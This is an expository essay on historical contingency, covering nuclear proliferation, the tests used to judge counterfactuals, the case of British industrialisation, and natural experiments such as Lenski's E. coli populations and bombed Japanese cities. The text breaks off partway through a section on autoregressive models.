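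The predicted wave of nuclear proliferation did not happen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted nine nuclear-armed countries in 2018: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Yusuf (2016) observes in *Nuclear Futures* that few matters of international security have been studied so closely and forecast so inaccurately. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation*, which summarises his research, reports that the weapons spread consistently more slowly than most experts expected, and that independent experts were further off than intelligence agencies.

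Some countries also gave up the weapons they had. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and they sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that both optimists and pessimists have pictured the number of nuclear powers as rising slowly from zero in 1945 to nine, as if by a law of history. He notes that this picture had persisted despite some fifteen years of research challenging it. It assumes that countries acquire nuclear weapons but never give them up. If that were true, and every country had some fixed chance of acquiring them each year, all countries would eventually have them.

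South Africa shows that a nuclear power can give up its weapons. The nuclear powers have held their weapons for roughly fifty "country-decades" in total, so one dismantling would suggest a rate of about 2 per cent per country per decade. That figure is hardly better than a guess because it rests on a single event. South Africa was also an unusual case, since its government disarmed as the Cold War was ending and white rule was about to end.

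A world with twenty or more nuclear powers looks feasible. West Germany, Japan and Sweden, among others, had the industry and the scientists to build a bomb well before 1975. A world with few nuclear powers and a world with many would both plausibly sustain themselves. A government whose rivals have no bomb has less reason to build one and would frighten its neighbours by trying, whereas a government surrounded by nuclear rivals would find it dangerous to disarm. This is the positive feedback of Arthur's adoption model, except that fear drives it rather than profit. The argument rests on incentives, though, and nobody has observed a world with many nuclear powers.

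Most countries that could build a nuclear bomb did not, even though competitive selection should have favoured a weapon that gives its owner an advantage no conventional army can match. Barnett and colleagues treat the countries that did acquire it as evidence that bans fail against such advantages. Many of the countries that went without had a substitute, because a nuclear ally had promised to defend them. Powerful states also used their strength to limit the spread, and those that already had the bomb had a motive to do so. The Brookings summary describes outside powers as having slowed proliferation and, more recently, assisted it, and it finds that outside help was a major factor over the long term.

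Kennedy was forecasting what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, which makes the forecast's failure harder to interpret. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban within months, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, followed in 1968. The Center says that many experts credit that treaty with keeping down the number of nuclear-armed countries. If they are right, more than one outcome was possible, and a small number of negotiators had real influence over which one occurred. But perhaps most governments never wanted the bomb enough to pay for it, in which case the forecasters misjudged demand and the number would have stayed low anyway. Either explanation would account for the low number.

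The number of possible end states also depends on how specifically they are described. Once physicists had discovered fission, some great power may have been very likely to build the bomb. The number of countries that would end up with it was probably less certain, and that number affects the danger of nuclear war.

It is too early to call the present pattern an end state. The treaty came into force in 1970, less than six decades ago. Restraint has lasted much longer than Kennedy's generation feared, but the record so far fits a temporary arrangement almost as well as a permanent one. A pattern with a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in each decade would have had a better than even chance of lasting this long, but would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting another 500 years. The present pattern could end if, for example, an ally stopped believing an American promise of protection,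 or one new nuclear power led its neighbours to follow.

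## How historians argue that events could have gone otherwise

Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear powers low depends on what governments would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so historians have to argue from a counterfactual, a statement about what would have followed if something in the past had been different. It has an antecedent (no treaty), a consequent (twenty nuclear powers) and principles that connect the two, such as a view of how governments respond when their neighbours arm.

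The political scientist Lebow (2000) argues in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* that counterfactual reasoning differs from ordinary history only in degree. Anyone who says that one event caused another assumes that, other things being equal, the second would not have happened without the first. Historians sometimes have good evidence to test this assumption. To find out how the First World War affected each age group in Britain, the historian Jay Winter used pre-war life insurance tables to project how many men would have died between 1914 and 1918 in peacetime, and compared that number with the actual deaths. Most counterfactuals have much weaker evidence behind them, so historians need a way to tell good ones from bad.

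### Six tests

The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests in 1996. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, goes through them in turn:

1. Clarity: say exactly what changes and what follows from it.
2. Logical consistency: the connecting principles must be compatible with one another and with the antecedent.
3. Historical consistency: alter as few well-established facts as possible.
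4. Theoretical consistency: the connecting principles must agree with well-established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: they must also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
6. Projectability: they must have other implications that researchers can check against further evidence.

Historical consistency, also called the minimal-rewrite rule, excludes a Napoleon with missiles but allows an Archduke Franz Ferdinand who survives Sarajevo. His survival is allowed because he died only after his driver took a wrong turn and stopped in front of the assassin. A change that looks small may depend on large ones. Some historians have argued that prompt quarantines would have saved many lives during the Black Death. Lebow objects that fourteenth-century towns would first have had to believe that people could affect the spread of disease, and then impose drastic limits on trade against their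 merchants' wishes.

The best-known dispute about logical consistency concerns railways. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without them the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly, partly because inventors would have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a society able to build cars would also have been able to build railways. Virmajoki thinks Elster's standard is too strict, because a counterfactual can remove railways and keep everything else we know about invention. Elster's objection weakens the claim about cars, but Fogel's main estimate relied on canals and wagons, which already existed.

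It is often hard to change one past event in a counterfactual without also changing others that the argument depends on. If Richard Nixon had won the very close presidential election of 1960, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than Kennedy. But Lebow points out that, for the same reason, Nixon might have sent American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

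The tests of theory and statistics are the weakest in practice because historians and political scientists agree on few theories. During the Cold War, experts on the Soviet Union tended to choose counterfactuals that suited their existing view of Soviet motives. Virmajoki would accept this variety and map the alternative histories that each school of thought allows. This is a reasonable way to explore possibilities, but it doesn't help decide between schools. Technology is a somewhat easier subject because the fuel an engine burned and the wages it saved can be measured.

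### Long chains and other routes

Another difficulty is that a counterfactual history requires every one of its steps to happen, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Lebow illustrates this with a deliberately extravagant example. If Mozart had lived to 65, he might have created a new style that kept romanticism in check. Weaker romanticism might have led to milder nationalism, and so to no First World War and no Holocaust.

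| Chance of each step | Three steps | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

A low probability for one alternative does not mean that the actual course of events was inevitable, because there are many other alternatives, and together they may be quite likely. Lebow therefore asks researchers to say whether they mean one specific alternative world, a class of similar worlds, or any world in which the outcome did not occur. The claim that Europe could have avoided war in 1914 is much easier to defend than a detailed account of the peace that would have followed.

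The same arithmetic applies to claims of inevitability. *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures* (Dunning 2017) explains how the sociologist Stanley Lieberson used it against the idea that early events fix a path. If a country has an 80 per cent chance of staying on its path at each of three steps, its chance of staying on the path throughout is only about 50 per cent.

Multiplying the chances of each step leaves out histories that go off course and come back. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that with better weather or communications, the Spanish Armada of 1588 could have landed an army and conquered England. But they expect that England would soon have freed itself, because Philip II's successor was much less capable and would have inherited an overextended empire. Lebow calls later developments of this kind second-order counterfactuals. They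 can greatly change the overall probability. Suppose a chain has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, and half of the histories that leave the path find another way to the next step. The chance of passing each step rises to 90 per cent, and the chance of reaching the end rises from 33 to 59 per cent. Histories commonly return to the path through simultaneous invention, since a rival may finish what the first inventor abandons.

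### Critical junctures

If decisions matter more at some times than at others, historians can concentrate on those times, which political scientists call critical junctures. James Mahoney defines a critical juncture as a point when people choose one of two or more options, after which it becomes steadily harder to return to the point where the others were open. His main case is nineteenth-century Central America, where liberal governments chose different ways of reforming landholding and the state. He partly attributes the twentieth-century military regimes of Guatemala and El Salvador, and the democracy of Costa Rica, to those choices.

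*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) gives a more general account, in which economic, cultural and organisational constraints on political action loosen for a relatively short period. Powerful people then have more plausible options than usual, and their decisions may have much larger effects. *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (Soifer, 2010) separates the permissive conditions that loosen the constraints from the productive conditions that then send cases in different directions. Without a productive condition, the loosening may change nothing. In the history of nuclear power, the lack of any established civilian design was a permissive condition, and the American navy's choice of light-water reactors was a productive one.

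A serious objection is that scholars pick out these periods in hindsight, working backwards from a lasting outcome to a moment that looks decisive. Historians rarely study moments that were just as open but led to no change. Capoccia and Kelemen list the treatment of such near misses among the main weaknesses of earlier research, and they hold that a critical juncture can end with the old arrangement restored. They recommend explicit counterfactuals and a close narrative of the decisions, which can show what the people involved knew and which options they seriously considered. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* raises the more basic objection that, without a theory of causality, it is hard to know what scholars mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some outcome.

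Scholars even disagree about whether a past event can have had a probability. Mahoney has argued that in a single case the real probability of an outcome is either 1 or 0, because it either happened or did not. Dunning replies that people routinely and sensibly judge how likely past events were. For example, officers reviewing a successful mission will want to know whether it was likely to succeed or merely lucky. Dunning's position seems better suited to studying technology, because a historian who assigns every actual outcome a probability of 1 cannot distinguish an outcome that almost didn't happen from one that was bound to happen.

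### Hindsight and expert judgement

In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who had not been told the result gave a British victory about a 34 per cent chance on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent, although he asked them to judge only from the description. Similarly, people told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent among those not told the result.

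Experts' judgments of contingency also depend on how they are questioned and what they have read. Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists in foreign policy when some peaceful resolution of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became inevitable, and when all the more violent outcomes became impossible. Logically the answers should match, but the experts saw substantially more contingency when they considered the violent outcomes. In another experiment, one group judged how inevitable the crisis had been. A second group also read about three junctures at which it might have gone differently, and a third was given those junctures with reasons for thinking each one plausible. The more detail the experts received, the more contingent they judged the crisis to be.

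The experts who saw the most contingency were not necessarily right. Vivid stories make events seem more probable even when readers know the stories are invented, so considering alternatives may replace one bias with another. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that when experts considered alternative histories one by one, the probabilities they gave could add up to more than the probability they gave to the whole set. Open-minded experts, who were better forecasters in his other studies, were more prone to this error.

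According to Lebow, the specialists who had the most faith in general theories of world politics were the most dismissive of plausible counterfactuals. When they accepted that an event could have gone differently, they were also the most likely to argue that later developments would have returned history to its actual course. Such developments are sometimes real, so the remedy is to require the same standard of evidence for the return to that course as for the departure from it.

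### Who has to produce the alternative?

Philosophers of science have argued over whether a successful science could have developed without, for example, quarks or genes, and over which side bears the burden of proof. Ian Hacking, who named the two sides contingentists and inevitabilists, described how inevitabilists challenge their opponents to "put up or shut up". They demand that anyone who says biology could have done without the idea of genes as the controllers of the organism describe that alternative biology.

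Kidd (2015), in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, thinks it is unfair to demand that critics of inevitability produce an alternative science. Genetics took generations of scientists, with laboratories and money, and no critic can reproduce that effort alone. Failing to produce an alternative therefore shows only how much work it would take. Kidd adds that inevitabilists cannot meet their own burden of proof, because they would have to show that the questions, instruments and institutions behind a result were inevitable too. If they assume those conditions, they are saying only that much the same inquiry would have led to much the same result.

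Kidd concludes that the only remaining question is how contingent science is. But that does not follow from the difficulty of proving inevitability. He says that an unwarranted claim may still be true, and he accepts that contingentists cannot produce their alternatives. The humble conclusion would be to leave many cases undecided.

The burden also depends on the exact claim. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, shows that the participants mean different things by contingency. Hacking thinks that scientists might have asked other questions, but that nature largely fixes the answer once they ask one. Andrew Pickering claims that physics could have been equally successful without quarks, which requires a far more elaborate alternative. James Cushing uses an alternative that already exists and fits the same observations. He argues that physicists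 could have preferred David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which hidden variables determine what happens, to Niels Bohr's.

Historians of technology can often point to at least part of the alternative. Engineers built gas-cooled reactors, for example, and the Ideal keyboard was on sale. No one can build an alternative industrial society, but a historian can describe a route to it and say which steps the evidence supports. Anyone who says that a technology would have arrived anyway is also making a counterfactual claim, and has to show that a rival inventor had the means and a reason to finish the work.

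### Why Britain industrialised first

The Industrial Revolution has attracted more of these arguments than any other technological change. In 1977 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts wrote about why England industrialized before France. Historians had usually looked for some English advantage and treated England's success as proof that the advantage mattered. Crafts argued that invention depends partly on chance. If a few breakthroughs in cotton spinning were decisive, France might have had an equal or better chance of making them and still have come second.

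A single outcome is weak evidence of how likely that outcome was, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that Britain had a 70 per cent chance of being first and France 30 per cent, or the reverse. Once she learns that Britain was first, she should be 70 per cent confident that Britain was the favourite. Four independent breakthroughs, all British, would raise her confidence to 97 per cent. But British advances in cotton, iron and steam were not independent, because these industries shared skilled mechanics and bought one another's machines. French inventors also made important advances, including chlorine bleaching and the Jacquard loom. The record is therefore weaker evidence that Britain was the favourite than a simple count of British breakthroughs suggests.

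Crafts separates the question of where industrialisation began from whether it had to happen at all. Four historians have given influential answers to both questions, and to the question of timing.

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz compared England with the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China. He found similar living standards and equally active markets until late in the eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its industries and could import from the Americas. China's main coalfields were far from the delta. Pomeranz calculated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018) have since estimated that the delta had fallen behind by the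 early eighteenth century, and Pomeranz has accepted an earlier date than he first gave. This weakens his claim that the two regions were equally prosperous until late in the century, but not his point about coal and land.

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable in Britain to invent machines that used fuel to save labour. He estimated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning several threads at once, would have returned 38 per cent a year in Britain but only 2.5 per cent in France, and would have lost money in India. The first steam engines burned so much coal that they were worth using only beside a mine, but engineers improved them until they were profitable even in countries with expensive fuel. Humphries and Schneider (2019) dispute Allen's claim about wages. They found that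 British hand spinners, mostly women and children, earned very little, so the jenny would have saved less money on labour.

Joel Mokyr argues that the decisive change was in what Europeans knew and believed. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009) and *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he describes scholars and craftsmen who exchanged useful knowledge across borders and believed that it could improve life. Europe's division into many states helped, because a thinker silenced by one ruler could move to another country. Many early inventors had little scientific training, which is a problem if the theory is meant to explain the first machines. The theory better explains why this wave of invention continued. Earlier waves, Mokyr argues, had faded because nobody understood why the techniques worked.

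Jack Goldstone also starts from growth that faded. In 2002 he described "efflorescences", periods of rising trade and invention such as those of Song China and the Dutch Golden Age. He argued that they were fairly common, and that Britain's became permanent because an unusual culture of engineering produced steam power and spread it through industry. In a chapter of *Unmaking the West* (2006), he suggested that the world might not have become modern if William of Orange's invasion of England in 1688 had failed.

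| | Did industrialisation have to happen? | Why in Britain? | Why then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranz | No, shortage of land could have stopped growth | Accessible coal and American land | Coal and imports relieved the shortage around 1800 |
| Allen | Likely once the machines paid | High wages and cheap coal together | Trade and London's growth had raised wages and expanded coal mining |
| Mokyr | No, but hard to stop once useful knowledge spread | Skilled craftsmen gave Britain a lead within Europe | The Enlightenment had joined science to practical work |
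| Goldstone | No, most periods of growth fade | A rare engineering culture | The settlement after 1688 protected that culture |

The four accounts require very different changes to the past. Moving China's coal is what Lebow calls a miracle counterfactual. It can help test whether coal mattered, but no Chinese or British ruler could have chosen it. Preventing Mokyr's Enlightenment would require changes in many countries at once, so in his account industrialisation is fairly secure by 1750, even without Britain. Allen's account depends more on Britain, since he doubts that any other country had the prices that made the first, inefficient machines worth developing.

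Goldstone's change is the smallest, because a storm could have stopped William's fleet, but five more steps have to follow. James II has to keep his throne and then bring England closer to the Catholic absolutism of France. Newton's mechanics has to lose its influence on English engineers, Thomas Newcomen must not build his steam engine of 1712, and nobody elsewhere can build an equivalent. If each of these steps had a 70 per cent chance once William had failed, the chance of all five would be about 17 per cent. The last step looks weakest. Researchers in Italy and Germany had already demonstrated the pressure of the air, and Denis Papin, a French Protestant working in Germany, made a small steam cylinder with a piston in 1690. Flooded British coal mines would also have needed pumps whoever was king. A failed invasion could easily have delayed steam power, but it is harder to show that it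 would have prevented it.

*Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), by Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini, traces the divergence between Europe and China to about the year 1000. Chinese people cooperated mainly through clans with a shared ancestor, while Europeans increasingly formed corporations of unrelated people, such as guilds, universities and self-governing towns. They argue that these forms of cooperation led, over centuries, to different political institutions and different treatment of new knowledge. If they are right, a different outcome to England's revolution of 1688 might have moved the first factories from Lancashire to Belgium or France, but probably not to the Yangzi delta.

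The hardest question remains whether any society would have industrialised without Europe. Belgium, the United States, Japan and every other later industrial country learned from Britain, directly or through other countries. Their success shows that industry could spread under many kinds of government, but not how often a farming society would invent industry unaided, because that has happened only once.

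## Measuring contingency with repeated runs and sudden shocks

Researchers can't rerun the Industrial Revolution, but they have run some smaller processes many times from the same starting point. The alternative histories in these experiments actually happen, so researchers can compare them directly instead of relying on counterfactual reasoning.

### Eight markets for the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website popular with teenagers. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among separate "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each of the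 two experiments had eight worlds of about 700 people, and every song started with no downloads in each world.

The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who could not copy each other, by its share of downloads in the group that saw no counts. They could also split that group in half at random and compare the halves to see how much two crowds of 700 would differ by luck alone. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between pairs of worlds. If a song took 2, 5 and 8 per cent of the downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 3, 3 and 6 points, and the average would be 4.

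The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second ranked them in a single column by number of downloads, which made popularity harder to ignore. In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and it varied more between worlds than luck alone would explain. Both effects were larger in the second experiment.

Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never became big hits, but a song of middling quality could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

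Every world predictably produced a few hits and many failures, but which songs became hits was much harder to predict. The differences between worlds seem to have been more than early noise, because Salganik and colleagues found that their measures of inequality and unpredictability levelled off well before the last visitors arrived. The Polya urn behaves the same way, with each run settling at its own share.

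The median visitor listened to only one song, so listening to one usually meant not hearing the others. Page considers this kind of exclusion important for path dependence.

In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts tested whether a false lead would last. They reversed the popularity ranking partway through, so that visitors saw the least downloaded songs listed as the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the best ones recovered in the long run. An early lead could therefore decide between songs of similar appeal, but could hold back a much better song only temporarily.

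Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it. But the worlds in their experiment were isolated, so a song overlooked in one could not be introduced from another where it was a hit. Useful technologies often do spread from places that adopted them to places that overlooked them. The experiment therefore shows how far outcomes can diverge when successes in one world cannot spread to the others.

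### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve genetically identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each day his laboratory moved 1 per cent of every population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiplied a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory froze a sample of each population that it could later revive.

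*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews results from more than 65,000 generations. All twelve populations grew faster than their ancestor and evolved larger cells. Many of the same genes changed in several populations, but the exact mutations were rarely the same. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Selection for growth on glucose made most populations about equally fit in the liquid in which they had evolved, but they differed considerably in their ability to grow on other foods, which had not been under selection.

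The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it and grew to several times its former size. The other eleven had still not evolved this ability after 65,000 generations, although it would have helped them greatly.

The ability might have needed either a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population, or earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in only one of them. To find out which, Blount revived frozen bacteria from 16 points in that population's history and let them evolve again in thousands of replays. If a single rare mutation had been enough, the ability should have been as likely to reappear from early samples as from late ones. But it reappeared only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. In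 Beatty's terms, the use of citrate was contingent upon something that had happened by then.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace the delay partly to competition. The mutation that allows bacteria to use citrate would have been slightly beneficial at the start, but bacteria that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outgrown any that had it. Adaptation to glucose then made the mutation harmful for a time. After further changes it became slightly beneficial again, and by then competition had eased enough for the citrate users to survive and improve.

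The experiment may be too short to show whether the populations have reached different end states. One success in twelve populations over 65,000 generations is one per 780,000 generations. If the chance were the same in every population and never changed, the average wait would be about 320 years at the laboratory's pace, and all twelve would eventually use citrate. The replays show that the chance does change, so this figure only illustrates how a very long delay can look like a permanent difference. Blount and colleagues also mention an experiment that selected intensely for citrate use and produced more citrate-using mutants. The outcome therefore depended on what the environment selected for as well as on history.

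The early leader does not always win. In another of the twelve populations, the line of bacteria that eventually took over was at first less fit than one that died out. When researchers reran evolution from frozen samples, the initially less fit line tended to win again, because it was more likely to produce further mutations with large benefits. In Page's example, petrol cars similarly overtook electric ones because they had more to gain from growth.

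Competition can also erase the effects of different histories. Researchers took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved its descendants to maltose, another sugar. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first but was nearly the same after 1,000 generations. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 experiments of various designs and found that such convergence is common among close relatives. It becomes weaker the longer the populations have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

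A sequence can also be repeatable even though each step depends on the last. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both strong repetition and frequent contingency, in which a mutation is beneficial only after certain others have occurred. If nearly every population acquires the first mutation, nearly all of them can then benefit from the second.

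### Bombed cities

Historians can't rerun events from frozen samples, but wars and political divisions sometimes disturb a settled pattern and then end. If a city is destroyed and later returns to its old rank, that suggests only one end state was possible. If an industry stays where a temporary shock pushed it, or a town continues to thrive after the original reason for its location is gone, that suggests several were possible.

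Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* uses the bombing of Japan in the Second World War to compare three theories of city size. If growth is random, every shock should have a permanent effect. If natural advantages such as harbours and plains decide a city's size, the effect of a temporary shock should soon wear off. If people and firms benefit from being near each other, a large enough shock might move them permanently to another city.

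American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed nearly half of their buildings. Davis and Weinstein found that most of the cities had regained their previous rank by size within about 15 years. This is strong evidence against random growth, and they took it as support for natural advantages.

They also looked much further back, using counts of archaeological sites for the earliest periods and population records from 725 on. For each period, they compared population density across 39 regions with the pattern in 1998. A rank correlation of 1 means the regions were in the same order, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

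| Period | Main features of the economy | Rank correlation with 1998 | Share of people in the five largest regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6000 to 300 BC | Hunting and gathering | 0.31 | 39% |
| 725 | Widespread farming | 0.71 | 20% |
| 1600 | Farming and foreign trade | 0.83 | 30% |
| 1872 | End of the feudal order | 0.78 | 18% |
| 1920 | Industry, with half the workforce still farming | 0.93 | 25% |
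| 1998 | Advanced industry | 1.00 | 41% |

The ranking of Japan's regions by population density was already recognisable in 725, when the country had about 4.5 million people. But after 1872 the population became much more concentrated. Davis and Weinstein concluded that natural advantages mostly determine which regions are dense, while the benefits of being near other people help to determine how dense they become. The correlations alone cannot confirm this, because the figures would be similar whether a region stayed dense because of its coastline or because each generation settled where the previous one had built.

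Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, looked more directly for multiple end states in 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries, and found no evidence of them. A bombed city typically recovered its population, its share of the country's manufacturing, and even the particular industries it had before.

A city's recovery from a shock is limited evidence that it has a single end state, because even a very destructive shock may be too small to move the city into a different stable condition. Suppose that people prefer the larger of two otherwise equal towns, one with 90,000 inhabitants and the other with 30,000. If bombing halves the larger town's population to 45,000, newcomers still choose it and it recovers. It would have to lose more than two thirds of its people before the smaller town took over. Both outcomes are stable,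 but an observer who saw only the bombing and the recovery would not learn that the smaller town could have taken over.

*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses records of individual city blocks in Hiroshima and finds that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years of the atomic bombing. Observed natural advantages do not explain this recovery. Perhaps shopkeepers returned to the old centre because they expected customers and other shopkeepers to return too. In that case, people's memory of the old city determined which of several possible outcomes occurred.

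### Portage towns and airports

Many North American towns grew up where waterfalls or rapids blocked boats. Traders had to carry their goods overland, and this work, called portage, attracted inns, warehouses and merchants. Some of the falls also powered early factories. Richmond in Virginia and Augusta in Georgia stand on the fall line, where rivers in the south-east drop for the last time before the sea. Railways and steam power later made these advantages nearly worthless.

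*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) examined such sites in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest. The fall line suits this kind of study because geology determined where it crosses each river long before anyone chose where to build. Researchers can compare these crossings with other places along the same line or river. Bleakley and Lin found that the old portage sites are still important, which they interpret as path dependence.

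People may have stayed simply because the houses and streets were already there, but that influence should fade as buildings wear out. If 2 per cent of a town's original buildings disappeared each year, only about 13 per cent would remain after a century. An earlier version of the research, *Portage*, reported that the importance of these sites had continued and even increased. That fits better with a town attracting people because other people already live there. The towns might also have another lasting advantage, such as a good site for a bridge, so the result depends on how well the comparison places match them.

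The division of Germany was a shock to air transport that lasted for decades and then ended. Berlin was the country's main air hub before the Second World War, but division left West Berlin surrounded by East Germany, and Frankfurt took over the role. If Berlin's natural advantages had determined the hub's location, the hub should have begun to move back after Germany reunited in 1990. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011), in *History and Industry Location*, found no sign of such a return. They see the move to Frankfurt as a shift from one stable location to another.

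Redding and colleagues' conclusion holds only if Frankfurt had not become the better site for a hub. Berlin has several times as many people and became the seat of government again in 1999, but Frankfurt is closer to much of western Germany's industry and population. They compared the two hubs before the war, during division and after reunification, which helps separate temporary effects from lasting ones. But they had only one move to study, and a hub might take longer to return than the two decades between reunification and publication.

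| Case | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cities | Bombing destroyed buildings and displaced people | Natural advantages, land ownership and expectations | Most cities returned to their old rank within about 15 years |
| American portage towns | Railways and new sources of power removed the original advantage | People and businesses already there | The towns remained important |
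| German air hub | Division cut Berlin off for about four decades | Berlin's size and position within the whole country | The hub moved to Frankfurt and stayed there |

These results can be reconciled if natural advantages and the presence of other people both matter. One would then expect recovery in Japan, where people left but their reasons for living there remained, and persistence in the portage towns, where people stayed after the original reason for living there had disappeared.

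The length of the shock matters too. Japanese cities could start rebuilding in 1945, before any rival had had much time to replace them, and many of their rivals were in ruins as well. Frankfurt had four decades to add runways and airline connections while Berlin could not compete. A country also has room for many large cities but very few air hubs, so Frankfurt's success directly reduced Berlin's chances.

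Like the railway gauges and the reactors, all three cases concern form, not the kind of society that results. But they support Allen and Donaldson's theoretical point that the same economic forces can allow one pattern in some geographies and several in others.

### Tracing the present to the distant past

Other researchers look for the lasting effects of old events by measuring something that happened long ago in many places and testing whether it predicts how those places differ now. The economist Melissa Dell, for example, studied the *mita*, a system under which Spain forced Peruvian villages to send workers to its mines between 1573 and 1812. She found that households in the affected districts consume about 25 per cent less today than households just outside them. Other studies link medieval massacres of Jews to later support for the Nazis, and the slave trade to mistrust in parts of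 Africa today.

The economist Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, argued that many of these results may be statistical illusions. Nearby places tend to be alike in climate, soil, language and much else. Two quantities that both change gradually across a map will often appear to be related even when they are not.

Researchers usually judge confidence in such a result by its t statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. They normally treat a value above about 2 as significant. Suppose a study covers 400 villages in 20 valleys, and all the villages in a valley are identical. The study really has 20 observations, but the standard formula treats it as having 400. This makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. A result with a true t statistic of 1, which could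 easily be luck, therefore appears to have a t statistic of 4.5 and looks almost certain.

To show how serious this could be, Kelly generated random patterns in which nearby points resembled each other and tested whether one pattern predicted another. The t statistics were so inflated that the apparent significance levels were wrong by several orders of magnitude. He then re-examined 27 published studies and found that, in most of them, random noise of this kind often predicted the modern outcome at least as well as the historical variable did.

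Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant. According to the paper's slides (2020), 14 of the 25 studies had reported t statistics above 3.3, which should occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

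Researchers can defend this work in several ways. A study like Dell's compares places close to either side of a border, so a gradual trend across the whole country is less likely to distort its results. Some studies also have written records of how the effect passed from one generation to the next, and these do not depend on the t statistic. Removing geographical trends may also remove part of a real effect, because the effect of an old institution that covered one large region would itself look like a regional trend. And an effect that is no longer significant may still exist, since the test shows only that the evidence for it is weak.

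There is also no agreed way to correct the problem. In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, Kelly reports that the available adjustments to the standard errors give markedly different answers. He proposes instead testing whether the historical variable predicts the modern outcome better than artificial noise with the same geographical structure. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, have since introduced a new regression method for data with strong geographical trends. The criticism is a good reason to distrust very large t statistics in this field, but each study needs to be checked individually.

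Even a sound result of this kind would show only that an old difference has lasted until now. The difference could still be fading, as the effect of the starting state faded in the model of a society with two conditions.

### Separating early events from recent ones

Page's distinction between outcome dependence and equilibrium dependence is clear in an urn but hard to apply to real data. Jackson and Kollman (2012), in *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence*, distinguish both from outcome independence, in which history does not matter at all. A standard equation for data collected over time shows the difference:

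yₜ = a + φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here yₜ is this year's value, such as a party's share of the vote, yₜ₋₁ is last year's value, *a* is a constant, and eₜ is this year's random shock. The number φ measures how much of last year's value carries over. After *n* years, a fraction φⁿ of any shock remains.

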